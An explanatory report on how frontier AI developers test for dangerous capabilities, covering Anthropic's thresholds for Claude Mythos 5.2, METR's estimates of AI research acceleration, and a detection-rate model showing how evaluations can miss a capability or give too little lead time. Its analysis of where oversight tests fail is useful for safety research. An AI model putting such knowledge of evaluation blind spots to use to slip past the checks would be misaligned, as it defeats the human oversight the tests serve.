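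In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biological risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance. The trial gives his doubt some support. If a new model removed the bottleneck in the DNA and virus tasks, the share of people completing all three core tasks could rise from 5% to as much as 69% with no improvement in cell culture. Testing for the bottleneck might give advance warning, but only if the missing skill develops gradually.

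### Early thresholds and safety margins

Developers try to allow for late or insensitive tests by setting their alarms below the level they consider dangerous. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It planned to set the alarm a sixfold increase below the dangerous level. A model just below the alarm in one test would therefore be tested again while it was still at least a 1.5-fold increase short of the dangerous level.

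Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (2024) also relied on early-warning tests, which the company aimed to repeat after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of finetuning progress. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. "High" covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model at this level. "Critical" covers capabilities that could open new routes to such harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well. In practice, reaching High is a warning that Critical may follow.

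A margin in compute is useful only to the extent that compute predicts the capability. If a capability jumps when its last component forms, a sixfold margin may include the whole jump or none of it.

Anthropic's policy allows the company to act on a forecast when applying its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet this threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. The second requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which capabilities improve, and it must be plausible that AI caused a substantial part of the doubling.

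On November 9, 2026, Anthropic said in its report on Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

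Acting on a forecast makes sense because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is already finished. Anthropic admitted in its November 2 filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

However, outsiders can't check the forecast because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It also kept forecasts for future models out of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), along with most of the evidence that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

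### Two measures of faster research

Anthropic's threshold has a component that should move first, which is how much AI speeds up the individual researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how far ahead of the overall pace it runs. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

Capabilities improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast, which means labour has to speed up roughly four to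 nine times. The speed-up in labour has to keep growing after that, because the easier discoveries run out sooner.

On these assumptions, research labour would run at several times its normal speed well before overall progress had doubled. That speed-up could give a much earlier warning than benchmark scores, but it is difficult to measure. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey as evidence that the risk from automated research was low, citing the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

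Even the overall pace is open to dispute. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

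With a threshold of 2, a pace of 2.03 triggers the alarm and 1.97 does not, but nobody can measure the pace that precisely. A developer who wants a margin for error should therefore start preparing at a lower figure, such as 1.5.

### How late a test can be

A test can miss a capability for some time after a system has acquired it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) offers a simple model of this delay. It places every system on a single scale of danger and assumes that each test looks for one level on that scale. A test can detect only a level that the system has reached, and it does so at a rate *k* per unit of the scale. Evaluators then take the highest level detected as their estimate of the system's danger.

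Once a system has gone a distance *m* past a threshold, the probability that evaluators have noticed is

1 − e^(−*km*).

On average, their estimate is about 1/*k* behind the truth. Bova and colleagues work through cases on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and danger rising by one unit per time step. Rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results:

| Tests beyond the threshold | Detection rate | Chance of missing the crossing entirely | Average delay if detected |
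|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good up to level 10 | 2 | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Equally good up to level 10 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Detection rate falls to 0.1 after level 6 | 2 | 9% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Detection rate falls to 0.1 after level 6 | 0.5 | 41% | 1.3 steps |

The delays in the last two rows look slightly better than those above them, but only because they exclude undetected crossings. If the threshold lies beyond the point where testing becomes sparse, evaluators miss more than 80% of crossings, however good their easier tests are. But if evaluators put all their effort into the most severe dangers, they have little idea how close a system is to the threshold until it has crossed it.

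By the same formula, a developer who wants a 95% chance of raising the alarm before a system reaches the dangerous level must set the alarm about 3/*k* below that level. This margin is 1.5 units with the better tests and 6 units with the weaker ones. In this example, 6 units is more than the distance from zero to the threshold.

The model is optimistic in assuming no false alarms. With real tests, an alarm set far below the danger level would often go off for systems that never become dangerous. Bova and colleagues also warn that developers under pressure may make the opposite mistake, dismissing an early warning as a false alarm and then looking for evidence to justify doing so. The biology results could easily be misused this way.

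A single scale of danger also fits composite capabilities badly, because a model that has mastered three of the four parts of replication has no obvious place on it. If the fourth part is necessary, the model may be harmless today and jump across most of the scale once it learns that part.

### The same lead in less time

Bova and colleagues measure delay in units of progress, but developers need calendar time to improve security, build safeguards or agree on a pause. If progress speeds up, the same technical lead gives them fewer months.

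METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's main estimate from the benchmark data as a factor of about 1.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies.

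Suppose that a component reliably appears a year before a dangerous capability at the old pace, and that developers test every three months. In the worst case, the component appears just after a test:

| Pace compared with before | Total lead | Lead left after a three-month wait for the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 12 months | 9 months |
| 1.4 | 8.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 1.9 | 6.3 months | 3.3 months |
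| 2.9 | 4.1 months | 1.1 months |

At 1.9 times the old pace, the total lead falls by almost half, but the usable part falls by nearly two-thirds because the wait for the next test stays the same. For a company that needs six months to improve its security, a lead that used to be comfortable is now too short. Testing more often would lengthen the usable part, but never beyond the total lead.

Tying tests to effective compute, as Anthropic did in 2023, automatically makes them more frequent when progress speeds up, but it doesn't speed up the response. In that policy's worst case, the remaining margin is a factor of 1.5 in effective compute, which lasts about two months if effective compute grows tenfold in a year, and one month at twice that pace. A margin measured in ordinary training compute would be even worse. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the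 acceleration, so a developer who tracked only training compute would not see the lead time shrinking.

The pace of progress may also change after the warning. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If progress starts at twice the old pace and doubles again over a year, a lead of 12 months at the old pace lasts about five months, compared with six if the pace stays at twice the old one. Forecasts of the pace have been poor so far. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

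Faster progress can make the tests less sensitive too. If evaluators need a fixed number of months to build each new test, doubling the pace of progress halves the number of tests for each unit of danger. In Bova and colleagues' example with the weaker tests, this would lower the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.25 and raise the chance of missing the crossing from 8% to 29%. To keep the same lead in months, developers would have to set their alarms earlier and build tests faster, perhaps with help from the AI systems that are speeding up the research.
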